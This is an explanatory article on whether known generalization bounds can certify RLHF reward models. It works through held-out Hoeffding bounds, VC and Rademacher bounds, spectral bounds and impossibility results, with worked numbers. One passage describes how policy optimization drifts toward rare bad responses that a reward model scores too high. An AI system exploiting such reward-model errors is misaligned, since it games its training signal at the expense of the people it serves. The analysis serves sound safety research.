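# Can Any Known Generalization Bound Certify a Reward Model?

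## What is a generalization bound, and what would it have to show about a reward model?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score that estimates how good people would find the response. Companies that build AI systems use reward models because human judgement is slow and expensive. They collect human opinions on a limited set of responses, fit the reward model to those opinions, and then train the AI system to write responses that the reward model scores highly. This training involves far more responses than people could read.

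Statistical learning theory studies how well a rule fitted to a sample works outside that sample. One of its main results is the generalization bound, a proved upper limit on a model's error over a whole source of data, computed from a finite sample and holding with a stated probability. If such a bound applied to a reward model, a developer would know before deployment how often its scores could be wrong. Whether any known bound applies depends on what "error" and "source of data" mean for a reward model, and neither is simple to define.

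### Training a reward model and using it

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) divides into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions, then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, and finally optimize the language model against the reward model's scores.

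Each preference comes from a person comparing two responses that the language model wrote to a prompt $x$. The chosen response is $y_c$ and the rejected one is $y_r$. Picking the better response is often easier and more reliable than giving each a mark out of ten. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into a single score $r(x,y)$.

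To get from choices to scores, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired contests. It makes the probability that a person picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ depend only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training then adjusts the network's weights to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the average over all comparisons of the loss

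$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

When the chosen response leads by three points the loss is about 0.05; when it trails by three points the loss is about 3.05.

Adding the same constant to every score does not change the results of these formulas, so a score of 7 has no meaning on its own. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment of deep learning theory, describes a reward model as a proxy and recommends judging it by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, its calibration and its downstream effects, never by the raw score. The Bradley–Terry formula is also an approximation to how people choose, though Lambert calls it useful and says it often works well.

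In the last step the object under training is a policy: the AI system seen as a rule $\pi$ that gives each response a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ for each prompt. The training procedure samples responses from the policy, scores them, and shifts probability toward the responses that scored well. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the standard objective, which is the average over prompts of

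$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the policy from which training started, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it. The second term uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

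$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}\left[\log \frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}\right].$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms. Suppose a starting policy gives two possible responses 50% each, and training moves them to 90% and 10%. The divergence of the new policy from the old is $0.9\ln 1.8 + 0.1 \ln 0.2$, or about 0.37 nats (0.53 bits). Because KL divergence is not symmetric, the divergence of the old policy from the new is different, at about 0.51 nats. KL divergence also appears in PAC-Bayes bounds, where it compares distributions over models instead of over responses.

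### Error, and the source of the data

Every generalization bound is relative to a source of data. For a reward model, this is the training distribution, from which the prompts and responses in its comparisons were drawn. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, write it as $\rho_{\text{label}}(x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, where the prompt comes from the labelling pool and the response comes from the starting policy or a mixture of several policies. They write the policy-induced distribution, which the reward model has to score once a policy has trained against it, as $\rho(x)\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Users may send different prompts from those the labellers saw, and the optimized policy $\pi_\theta$ certainly answers differently, since training was meant to change the answers.

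Theorems in this area assume that the comparisons are independent and identically distributed, meaning that they all come from the same distribution and the outcome of one has no influence on another. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls independence the only unverifiable assumption in his framework and advises checking it case by case. Preference data often fit this assumption poorly. The UltraFeedback dataset, which Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use to train reward models in *VRM*, has four responses to each prompt. These form six possible pairs, and each response appears in three, so misjudging one response can produce several errors. To avoid this, a careful evaluator would keep one pair per prompt.

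The natural error measure for a reward model is pairwise error, the share of comparisons in which it scores the rejected response at least as high as the chosen one. Liu and colleagues use this definition, which counts ties as mistakes. $R$ denotes the pairwise error over the whole distribution, and $\hat R$ denotes the pairwise error on a sample. The generalization gap is $R$ minus the error on the training data. A reward model that misorders 15% of its training comparisons and 25% of new ones has a gap of ten percentage points. A small gap doesn't show that a model is accurate, since a model that scores at random is wrong half the time on both training and new data and has a gap of zero.

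A generalization bound can cover pairwise error even though training minimizes a different quantity, the loss. The standard theorems need a quantity with a known range, which pairwise error has because each comparison contributes either 0 or 1, whereas the loss has no upper limit. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) bounds the accuracy of language models trained on automatically checkable tasks, even where training optimized a richer objective.

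A generalization bound is then a recipe $B$ that turns a sample $S$ of $m$ comparisons into a number such that

$$\Pr_S\big[R \le B(S)\big] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The probability is over the random draw of the sample. With $\delta = 0.05$, if we repeatedly drew fresh samples, the limit would fall below the true error at most one time in twenty. A particular reward model's error is a fixed but unknown number, so this is not a 95% probability about that model.

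A bound can be a correct theorem and still be vacuous, meaning it is no better than what we know without it. An upper bound of 100% on the error rate is vacuous for any model. For pairwise error, a bound of 50% or more is vacuous, because tossing a coin for each comparison achieves 50% without a reward model.

### The held-out bound

The simplest useful bound needs comparisons that played no part in training or selecting the reward model. Take $m$ of them and record a 1 for each that the model misorders and a 0 for each that it gets right. Because the model was already fixed, these records behave like $m$ independent tosses of a coin that lands on "error" with probability $R$. The danger is an unluckily easy sample, one on which the observed error $\hat R$ falls well short of $R$. Hoeffding's inequality, published by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding in 1963, limits that danger:

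$$\Pr\big[\hat R \le R - \varepsilon\big] \le e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}.$$

Langford gives a short proof of the version for coin tosses. If $Z$ is the number of errors, a small $Z$ means a large $e^{-\lambda Z}$ for any positive $\lambda$, and Markov's inequality limits how often a positive quantity can exceed a multiple of its average. Because the tosses are independent, the average of $e^{-\lambda Z}$ is the product of $m$ identical factors, $Re^{-\lambda} + 1 - R$. With the best choice of $\lambda$, the probability that $Z/m \le R-\varepsilon$ is at most $e^{-m\,\mathrm{kl}}$, where $\mathrm{kl}$ is the KL divergence between a coin with bias $R-\varepsilon$ and a coin with bias $R$. That divergence is at least $2\varepsilon^2$, which gives the inequality above.

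Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the held-out bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R \le \hat R + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Suppose a reward model misorders 2,500 of 10,000 fresh comparisons, an error of 25%. For 95% confidence, $\ln(1/0.05)$ is about 2.996. Dividing that by 20,000 gives about 0.00015, whose square root is about 0.0122. Adding this to the observed error gives an upper bound of about 26.2% on the true pairwise error, with 95% confidence.

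| Fresh comparisons | Margin added at 95% confidence | Limit if the observed error is 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.2 points | 37.2% |
| 1,000 | 3.9 points | 28.9% |
| 10,000 | 1.2 points | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 0.4 points | 25.4% |

The calculation does not use the number of weights in the network. Six errors in 24 comparisons give a limit just under 50%, so two dozen labels can be enough for a non-vacuous bound. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999% moves the limit for 10,000 comparisons only from 26.2% to 27.6%. Hoeffding's formula is slightly loose, and Langford recommends an exact calculation with the binomial distribution instead. A computer does this at once, and it lowers the 26.2% limit to about 25.7%.

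The condition that the model be fixed beforehand is easy to break. A developer might train 100 versions of a reward model and keep the one with the lowest error on those same 10,000 comparisons. That version's low error is partly luck. To be valid, the bound must hold for all 100 versions at once, which the developer can arrange by allowing each a failure probability of $\delta/100$. This raises the margin from 1.2 to 1.9 points and the limit from 26.2% to 26.9%.

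Choosing among 100 versions loosens the bound only slightly. Training uses the training comparisons to choose among all the settings of billions of weights, so the coin-toss argument fails completely for the error on those comparisons. A network that has memorized them all has zero training error, whatever its true error. Bounds computed from training data therefore add a penalty for the freedom that training had, and the families of bound differ largely in how they measure that freedom. Zhu and colleagues note that in their setting the penalty disappears, leaving only a Hoeffding term, when fresh labelled data are available and the choice of model did not depend on them.

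The main reason to want a bound from training data is that it leaves every label available for training. Comparisons set aside for testing cannot improve the model, and Langford points out that for some combinations of problem and algorithm, the missing examples make the difference between an error of 50% and an error of zero. This matters when labels number in the hundreds, but a developer with a hundred thousand comparisons can spare ten thousand of them. Any bound computed from training data has to match the held-out bound, which gives 26.2% and takes one square root to compute. A training-data bound of, say, 40% would be a mathematical achievement with no practical use to that developer.

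### Explaining networks and certifying one

Theorists also want to explain why a network with enough weights to memorize its training set often does well on new data, when it might be expected to do badly. A held-out bound does not explain this. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) judges a theory of generalization by how well it predicts changes in the gap when someone widens the network, deepens it or enlarges the training set. The paper calls the test-set bound "essentially silent" as a theory, because it depends on every detail of one network and one dataset. It looks instead for generalization measures, which are numbers computed from a trained network and its training data that should rise and fall with the gap, with or without a proof.

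Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) make a similar complaint in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, where they certify AI judges, language models that classify another model's outputs as safe or unsafe. If two judges have equal held-out error, they get the same held-out bound, even if one's fine-tuning update takes a thousand bits to write down and the other's takes a million. The bound therefore doesn't show how much the shorter update's simplicity contributed to its success.

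These objections are fair when made against an explanation, but they don't apply to a certificate, because its user wants to know how often the reward model is wrong and doesn't need to know why. A good explanation would still help certification a great deal in one situation, when nobody has labels yet. A developer about to optimize a policy can't test the reward model on responses the policy doesn't yet produce, so only a theory could predict the error on those responses.

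### Four tests for a certificate

People who call a reward model reliable may mean that its average error is low on familiar data, that its average error is low on the outputs of a policy optimized against it, or that it has no rare but serious errors. Evidence for one of these claims can be worthless for the others. Four questions help to establish what a given bound supports:

1. Can someone compute the number, and is it non-vacuous?
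2. Does it concern the model actually in use?
3. Does it concern the data that the model will meet?
4. Does it concern the error that matters, which means disagreement with true human preference, and rare large errors as well as the average?

Some theorems give bounds that cannot be computed in practice. Several results on RLHF contain the reward model's mean squared error against the true reward. Tang and colleagues acknowledge in their own analysis that pairwise labels usually do not reveal this error, since a choice between two responses shows which one a person liked better but not by how much. Such a theorem can show which factors make matters worse, but it cannot give a developer a percentage. The held-out bound can be computed because it needs only a count of errors.

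Many PAC-Bayes bounds apply not to the trained network itself but to a randomized version that draws new weights for each prediction. Langford warns that his own bound of this kind is not precisely a bound on the trained classifier. Other bounds apply to a compressed copy of the network. Lamb and colleagues use such a bound, but they treat the compressed judge as the one to deploy, so the bound covers the deployed model. A held-out bound covers exactly the tested network, until the next round of fine-tuning.

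Lamb and colleagues state that their certificates require the generator (the model whose outputs the judge reads) to keep the same weights, decoding procedure and system prompt, and the prompts to keep coming from the same distribution. If any of these changes, the certificate has to be recomputed on labelled data from the new distribution. That is a reasonable condition for a safety filter on a finished product. In RLHF, however, training deliberately changes the generator with each update, and Ackermann and colleagues observe that the reward model's scores become inaccurate as the generator moves away from the responses that people labelled.

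The choice of dataset matters even without optimization. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them all on comparisons from UltraFeedback. A model's performance depended partly on how well its training data covered the kinds of comparisons in the test. A held-out bound computed on safety-related comparisons would have been valid for those comparisons but would have given no assurance about general instruction-following.

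The error that matters is the hardest of the four to specify. Pairwise error measures disagreement with recorded labels, and those labels are noisy. If people choose one response over another 75% of the time, even a perfect reward model disagrees with a quarter of the labels on that pair, so an error limit of 26.2% might describe an excellent reward model or a mediocre one. Labels also don't always come from people. UltraFeedback's come from GPT-4, so a bound computed from them limits disagreement with GPT-4.

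Pairwise error also weights every mistake equally, so misordering two nearly equal answers counts as much as ranking a dangerous answer above a harmless one. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the starting policy's responses is of a bad type that the reward model scores far too high. About two comparisons in 10,000 will contain such a response, so getting all of them wrong adds only 0.02 percentage points to the pairwise error, about a sixtieth of the margin in the worked example. But an optimizer shifts the policy toward the responses that the reward model scores highest, which are these bad ones.

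Testing for rare errors is possible in principle, if labellers can recognize them. When $m$ independent trials produce no errors, the exact calculation gives an upper limit on the true error rate of about $\ln(1/\delta)/m$, which is roughly $3/m$ at 95% confidence. Ten thousand comparisons without a serious error are therefore still consistent with a rate of three in 10,000. To lower the limit to one in a million, a developer would need about three million comparisons without such an error, all drawn from the distribution on which the reward model will be used.

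## Why do classical bounds say nothing useful about deep networks?

A developer who keeps the best of 100 reward models can account for that choice by allowing each model's bound a failure probability of $\delta/100$. Classical theory treats training the same way, except that the candidates include every network that training could have produced. If the sample accurately estimates the error of all of them at once, it doesn't matter which one training produces, or how.

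This property is uniform convergence. Let $\mathcal H$ be a class of models, such as all the functions that one architecture can compute as its weights vary, and let $\hat R(h)$ be the error of model $h$ on $m$ training examples. Uniform convergence holds to within $\varepsilon$ if

$$\Pr_S\Big[\sup_{h \in \mathcal H} \big|R(h) - \hat R(h)\big| \le \varepsilon\Big] \ge 1-\delta,$$

where sup takes the largest value over the class. The trained network belongs to the class, so its true error is then at most its training error plus $\varepsilon$. Everything depends on how large $\varepsilon$ has to be. Researchers have mostly studied this with image classifiers, but the mathematics is the same when $R$ is pairwise error.

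### Counting the candidates

Computers store weights to finite precision, so the class contains some finite number $N$ of networks. Allowing each a failure probability of $\delta/N$ in Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

A network with ten million weights of 32 bits each has $2^{320{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, so $\ln N$ is about 222 million. With 50,000 training examples, the margin is $\sqrt{222{,}000{,}000 / 100{,}000}$, which is about 47, or 4,700 percentage points. With one-bit weights, the margin is still 830 points. For a margin of five points, the 32-bit network would need about 44 billion examples.

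Counting settings is crude, because many settings compute almost the same function. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension depends instead on which labellings a class of functions can produce. A class shatters a set of inputs if it can produce every possible assignment of two labels to those inputs. The VC dimension $d$ is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Straight lines in the plane can separate three points (not in a row) in all eight possible ways, but any four points have at least one labelling that no line can produce, so the VC dimension of straight lines is three. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain the central theorem of the classical theory in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. It states that a class has uniform convergence for every possible data distribution exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and a smaller VC dimension gives a stronger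 guarantee.

*The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) gives the usual bound, with $C$ a constant:

$$\sup_{h \in \mathcal H}\big|R(h) - \hat R(h)\big| \le C\sqrt{\frac{d\ln(em/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}}.$$

By the formula, a margin of five points takes roughly 3,200 examples per unit of VC dimension. Setting $d$ equal to the number of weights is a rule of thumb that probably gives too low a value for deep networks. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) proved in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* that a network of ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, has VC dimension at most of order $WL\log W$ if it has $W$ weights in $L$ layers, and that some architectures come close to this. Even the low estimate of $d$, ten million, requires 32 billion examples. At 50,000 examples the formula breaks down, because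 $m$ is so far below $d$ that the logarithm is negative.

### Networks that can fit noise

Rademacher complexity measures the flexibility of a class on the actual data. Toss a fair coin for each example to get $\sigma_i = +1$ or $-1$, find the member of the class whose losses line up best with the coins, and average over many rounds of tossing:

$$\mathfrak R = \mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{h \in \mathcal H} \frac1m \sum_{i=1}^m \sigma_i\,\ell_i(h)\Big],$$

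where $\ell_i(h)$ is 1 if $h$ gets example $i$ wrong and 0 otherwise. A standard theorem then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + 2\mathfrak R + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}} \quad\text{for every } h \in \mathcal H.$$

Suppose the class can produce any pattern of right and wrong answers. The best member is then wrong wherever the coin gave $+1$ and right everywhere else, so $\mathfrak R$ is one half and $2\mathfrak R$ is 100%. At 95% confidence and 50,000 examples, the last term adds 1.6 points. The bound on the error rate of a network with no training errors is therefore 101.6%.

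A network with ten million weights has more than enough to fit arbitrary labels. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) proved that a two-layer ReLU network can fit any labels on $n$ examples if it has $2n$ weights plus one for each input value. For 50,000 small colour images of 3,072 values each, that is 103,072 weights, about 1% of ten million. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, and ordinary training might never find them, so Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment to check.

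"Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization" trained standard image classifiers on the true labels and again on random labels, with the same training settings. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes, and ImageNet has about 1.28 million in 1,000 classes. Random labels are unrelated to the images, so any success on the training set is memorization. The results below come from runs without weight decay, dropout or data augmentation, the usual methods for reducing overfitting.

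| Network and data | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Three-hidden-layer perceptron, CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 52.39% |
| Three-hidden-layer perceptron, CIFAR-10 | random | 100% | 10.48% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | true | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

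Memorizing noise lengthened training by only a small constant factor. Weight decay did not reliably prevent memorization. With it, the Inception network and the perceptrons still fitted random labels on CIFAR-10 perfectly, though AlexNet did not.

The experiment shows that a bound cannot be useful here if it depends only on the architecture, the number of examples, the images and the training error. These are all the same in the two Inception runs on CIFAR-10, one with true labels and one with random labels, so the bound is the same for both. The true error on random labels is 90%, so a valid bound must nearly always be at least 90% there. It is therefore also at least 90% on the true labels, where the error is about 14%. VC and Rademacher bounds over the whole hypothesis class are of this kind. Zhang and colleagues add uniform stability, which measures how sensitive a training algorithm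 is to replacing one example, because it takes no account of how the labels relate to the images.

The same reasoning applies to reward models. If a reward model is large enough to fit preference labels chosen by coin toss, its true pairwise error on such data is still 50%, and a bound of this kind will almost never guarantee an error below 50% on real preferences.

The argument does not apply to a formula that also depends on the learned weights, since the two runs end with different weights. It also does not apply to one that depends on the labels or the data distribution. Many later bounds relied on the size of the weights.

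### The spectral bound

A network that has to memorize noise might need larger weights than one that has learned a real pattern. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) turns this idea into a theorem. It measures a layer's size by the spectral norm $\|A_i\|_\sigma$ of its weight matrix $A_i$, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. ReLUs never increase the distance between two vectors, so the product of the spectral norms limits how much the network can magnify a difference between two inputs.

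The product enters the proof through another way of counting. Replace each weight matrix with a nearby one from a finite list, and let $\hat X_i$ be the data after layer $i$ in the rounded network and $X_i$ the data in the original. If rounding the next matrix introduces a fresh error of $\epsilon_{i+1}$, then

$$\|X_{i+1} - \hat X_{i+1}\| \le \|A_{i+1}\|_\sigma\,\|X_i - \hat X_i\| + \epsilon_{i+1}.$$

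An error in the first layer can therefore be multiplied by the norm of every later layer. The lists must be finer, and so longer, to keep the final error small. The logarithm of the number of combinations controls the Rademacher complexity, much as $\ln N$ controlled the margin above.

The theorem also uses the classifier's margin on each example, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other. (For a reward model, the natural counterpart is the chosen response's lead over the rejected one.) With high probability, for every $\gamma > 0$, the true error is at most the share of training examples with a margin of $\gamma$ or less, plus a term of order

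$$\frac{\|X\|_2}{\gamma m}\,\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{L}\|A_i\|_\sigma\Big)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{L} q_i^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2},$$

plus a small term for confidence. This leaves out constants and logarithms. $\|X\|_2$ is the square root of the summed squared lengths of the inputs. To get $q_i$, add up the lengths of the rows of $A_i - M_i$ and divide by the layer's spectral norm. The $M_i$ are reference matrices that the theorist fixes in advance, often zero. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, show why the choice of reference is free: adding the same function to every member of a class leaves its Rademacher complexity unchanged. What counts is the spread of the class, and nothing in the mathematics favours small weights as such.

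Doubling the last layer's weights doubles both the product and the margins without changing any classification. Dividing by $\gamma$ is essential because it cancels this change in scale.

The product becomes huge because it multiplies the worst cases of all the layers. If each of ten layers can at most double the length of a vector, the product is 1,024. With zero reference matrices, the last factor is at least 31.6. With 50,000 inputs of length 1 and margins of 10, the whole term is then at least 14.5, or 1,450%, before including the constants. If each layer can triple a vector's length instead, the term is 58 times larger. An input would be magnified 1,024 times only if the direction that each layer stretches most came out as the direction that the next layer stretches most, all the way through the network. There is no reason to expect real inputs to line up like this, and the margins in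 the example are only 10.

The bound is clearly better than VC dimension at distinguishing between networks. Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels, and found that margins were smaller, relative to spectral complexity, with random labels. But the bound doesn't give a useful error percentage. According to *Bound to Disagree* (2026), bounds based on weight norms are generally vacuous for deep networks when they can be computed at all, and some increase as generalization improves.

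### When more data makes the bound worse

A loose bound could still track test error by falling as the training set grows. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested this with five-layer networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They updated the weights after every example and stopped once 99% of the training set had a margin of at least 10. Test error fell roughly as $m^{-0.43}$, where $m$ is the number of training examples. But the product of spectral norms rose about in proportion to $m$, and the spectral bound and a closely related one rose at least as fast as $m^{0.68}$, even though both have the training-set size in their denominators. At those rates, sixteen times as much data cuts the error by a factor of 3.3 and multiplies the bounds by at least 6.6. The trend was better with larger batches, so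 the result depends on how the network is trained. It is still a problem for these bounds, since even the old parameter-counting bounds shrink with more data.

Nagarajan and Kolter attribute this failure to uniform convergence itself, and they support this with an example that can be worked out by hand. Each input has a few signal coordinates and $D$ noise coordinates, where $D$ is much larger than the number of training examples $m$. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The signal is $2y\mathbf u$, where $\mathbf u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt m$, and the noise is Gaussian with a squared length of about 32. A linear classifier starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step on each training example. Its signal weights are then $2m\mathbf u$, and its noise weights are the sum of $y_i \times \text{noise}_i$ over the training examples.

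On a new example, the signal contributes 4 to the score in the correct direction. The new noise is unrelated to the stored noise, so it contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of about $32\sqrt{m/D}$, which is roughly 1 if $D$ is a thousand times $m$. The classifier is therefore almost always right. On a training example, the noise matches its stored copy and adds about 32, for a total of about 36. If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example but keep the signal and the label, the total becomes about $4 - 32 = -28$, and the classifier gets every altered example wrong.

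Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the altered training set was exactly as likely to be drawn as the real one. Uniform convergence lets a theorist ignore unlucky samples with a total probability of $\delta$, but they must be the same samples for every classifier in the class. If $\delta$ is at most 1/4, some training set and its altered version both remain. The classifier trained on one has almost no true error but 100% error on the other, so the uniform convergence bound must be nearly 100%. The formal theorem requires $D$ to be at least of the order of $m\ln(m/\delta)$ and $m\ln(1/\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ limits the classifier's actual generalization gap. The best uniform convergence bound is then at least $1-\epsilon$, even if the class is limited to the classifiers that this algorithm produces. This is consistent with the theorem about finite capacity because, as *On the Generalization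 Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) notes, uniform convergence can be necessary for learnability in general and still fail to explain one algorithm on one distribution.

Nagarajan and Kolter found something similar in a real network, a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units that they trained to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions. Its test error fell steadily with more training data. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified the whole altered set, even with 60,000 points.

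Nagarajan and Kolter's proofs that uniform bounds can be vacuous concern particular constructed problems, and they say that uniform convergence might still work with explicit regularization such as weight decay. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) therefore overstates their result when it credits them with proving that every uniform bound over a set chosen without the data must be vacuous in deep learning. Their argument also needs the two-sided definition of uniform convergence, which forbids a sample error far above the true error as well as one far below it, although only a sample error that is too low is dangerous to someone relying on the model. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that no such result is possible for one-sided convergence. Every classifier in the reduced class has a tiny true error, so its true error cannot exceed its sample error by much.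 But using this fact to certify a model would be circular, because it requires knowing beforehand that all the classifiers are good.

*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) compares the trained model with a surrogate that may fit the training data less closely but belongs to a well-behaved class. The generalization gap splits into the surrogate's own gap, which uniform convergence can control, and two differences between the model and the surrogate, which need separate arguments. In a problem modelled on Nagarajan and Kolter's, discarding a few bits of information is enough to produce such a surrogate. In a regression example, the surrogate is the model that training would have found without noise in the labels. Nobody can compute that surrogate from real data, so the analysis helps to explain why some models generalize but doesn't give developers a bound they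 can calculate.

### Why no formula can be tight everywhere

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, proved that there are limits to what a cleverer formula can achieve, even one with no connection to uniform convergence. They call a bound uniformly tight if it comes close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every data distribution. They first consider formulas that use the trained model, the training set and the class, but no fresh data and no description of the algorithm.

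When a class has a large VC dimension $d$ and the training set has $n \le d/2$ examples, no formula that uses only the trained model and the training set can reliably estimate the true error to within $(d-n)/4d$, which is at least 1/8, apart from corrections that vanish as $d$ grows. The proof compares two learners on $d$ inputs that the class shatters, with labels assigned at random and the training set drawn from those inputs. One learner picks at random among the models that fit the training set perfectly. It has to guess on the inputs it hasn't seen, which are at least half of the total, so on average at least a quarter of its answers are wrong. The other learner happens to favour the true labelling and makes no errors. It is impossible to tell from the trained model and the training set which learner was used, so any single formula will be off by about 1/8 or more for at least one of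 them in roughly half of all cases.

With $d$ at ten million and $n$ at 50,000, the unavoidable error is about 25 percentage points. In a two-way choice such as a pairwise comparison, always guessing 25% would be just as accurate, because the two learners have errors of zero and about 50%. A held-out bound avoids the problem because a few dozen fresh labels would be enough to tell the two learners apart.

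Knowing the training algorithm helps less than one might expect. The paper's next theorem applies to overparameterized settings, which Gastpar and colleagues define as those where no algorithm can learn all the distributions under consideration from $n$ examples. Suppose an algorithm learns some of these distributions well, and samples from them often look just like samples from the others. Given such a sample, the algorithm returns an answer that suits the distributions it learns well, but the sample doesn't show whether it came from one of them. The better the algorithm does on those distributions, the harder it is to estimate its error across all the distributions under consideration.

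Parity functions, which report whether the number of ones among certain input bits is odd, are a concrete example. Any two of them disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a learner that picks one is either perfect or no better than chance. Gastpar and colleagues consider deterministic algorithms that fit the data and favour a linear subspace of these functions. When there are at least six examples but no more than the number of input bits, no estimator can come within 25 percentage points of the true error with 68% reliability on every parity problem. Parities are very different from human preferences, but neural networks can represent them, and certain architectures can learn them by gradient descent.

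One of the new impossibility theorems in *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) covers training sets of at most $\sqrt d/10$ examples, where $d$ is the VC dimension. This condition is severe. A VC dimension of ten million allows only 316 examples, and 50,000 examples would need a VC dimension of 250 billion. The paper lists much of the range between $\sqrt d$ and $d$ as an open question. It also proves that a tight bound exists for any algorithm that is sufficiently stable on the distributions in question, which roughly means that removing several training examples barely changes its loss. To use this result, a developer would have to establish that reward-model training is stable on real preference data.

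These theorems do not rule out bounds that depend on both the algorithm and the data distribution. *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error* (2025) concludes that overparameterized models require a measure that depends on the distribution, and suggests cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. It acknowledges that this can require a lot of computation and that the theoretical guarantees require an estimate of the algorithm's stability.

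A bound can also be valid for every distribution but tight only for some. PAC-Bayes bounds work this way. They build in a guess about which models are likely to suit the data, in the form of a distribution over models fixed before anyone sees the data. If the guess is poor, the bound is large but still valid. The results of Zhang, Nagarajan, Gastpar and their colleagues don't rule out a small bound of this kind for a particular reward model trained on real human preferences.

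## Which measures predict how well a deep network generalizes?

A bound that is too large to read as an error rate might still rank networks correctly. Suppose the spectral bound is 1,450% for one reward model and 2,900% for another. Both figures are vacuous, but if networks with lower values reliably had smaller generalization gaps, a developer could pick the model with the lower value without any fresh labels. Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, says one reason to study generalization measures is that there is sometimes too little data for a held-out test. A measure needs a good record of predicting generalization before anyone uses it this way, and researchers have tested measures by training thousands of networks.

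### Forty measures and ten thousand networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) made the first large comparison in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They varied seven hyperparameters, which are settings that a developer chooses before training. Two were the network's width and depth, and the other five controlled training: the batch size (how many examples go into each update of the weights), the learning rate (how large each update is), the optimizer (the rule for making updates), dropout (switching off random units during training) and weight decay (steadily shrinking the weights). They used three options for each hyperparameter and trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 with all $3^7 = 2{,}187$ combinations. Including repeats and a run on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, they trained more than 10,000 networks, and they computed over 40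 measures.

Each network was trained until its average training loss reached about 0.01. If the networks had instead been trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, some would have fitted their training examples more closely than others, and training loss alone would have predicted much of the generalization gap (the difference between test error and training error). Nearly all the networks ended with over 99% training accuracy, so ranking them by generalization gap is almost the same as ranking them by test error.

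To score a measure, the study uses Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of networks. A pair counts as $+1$ if the network with the higher measure also has the larger gap, $-1$ if it has the smaller gap, and 0 if there is a tie. For $N$ networks with measures $\mu_i$ and gaps $g_i$, τ is the average:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} \operatorname{sign}(\mu_i-\mu_j)\,\operatorname{sign}(g_i-g_j).$$

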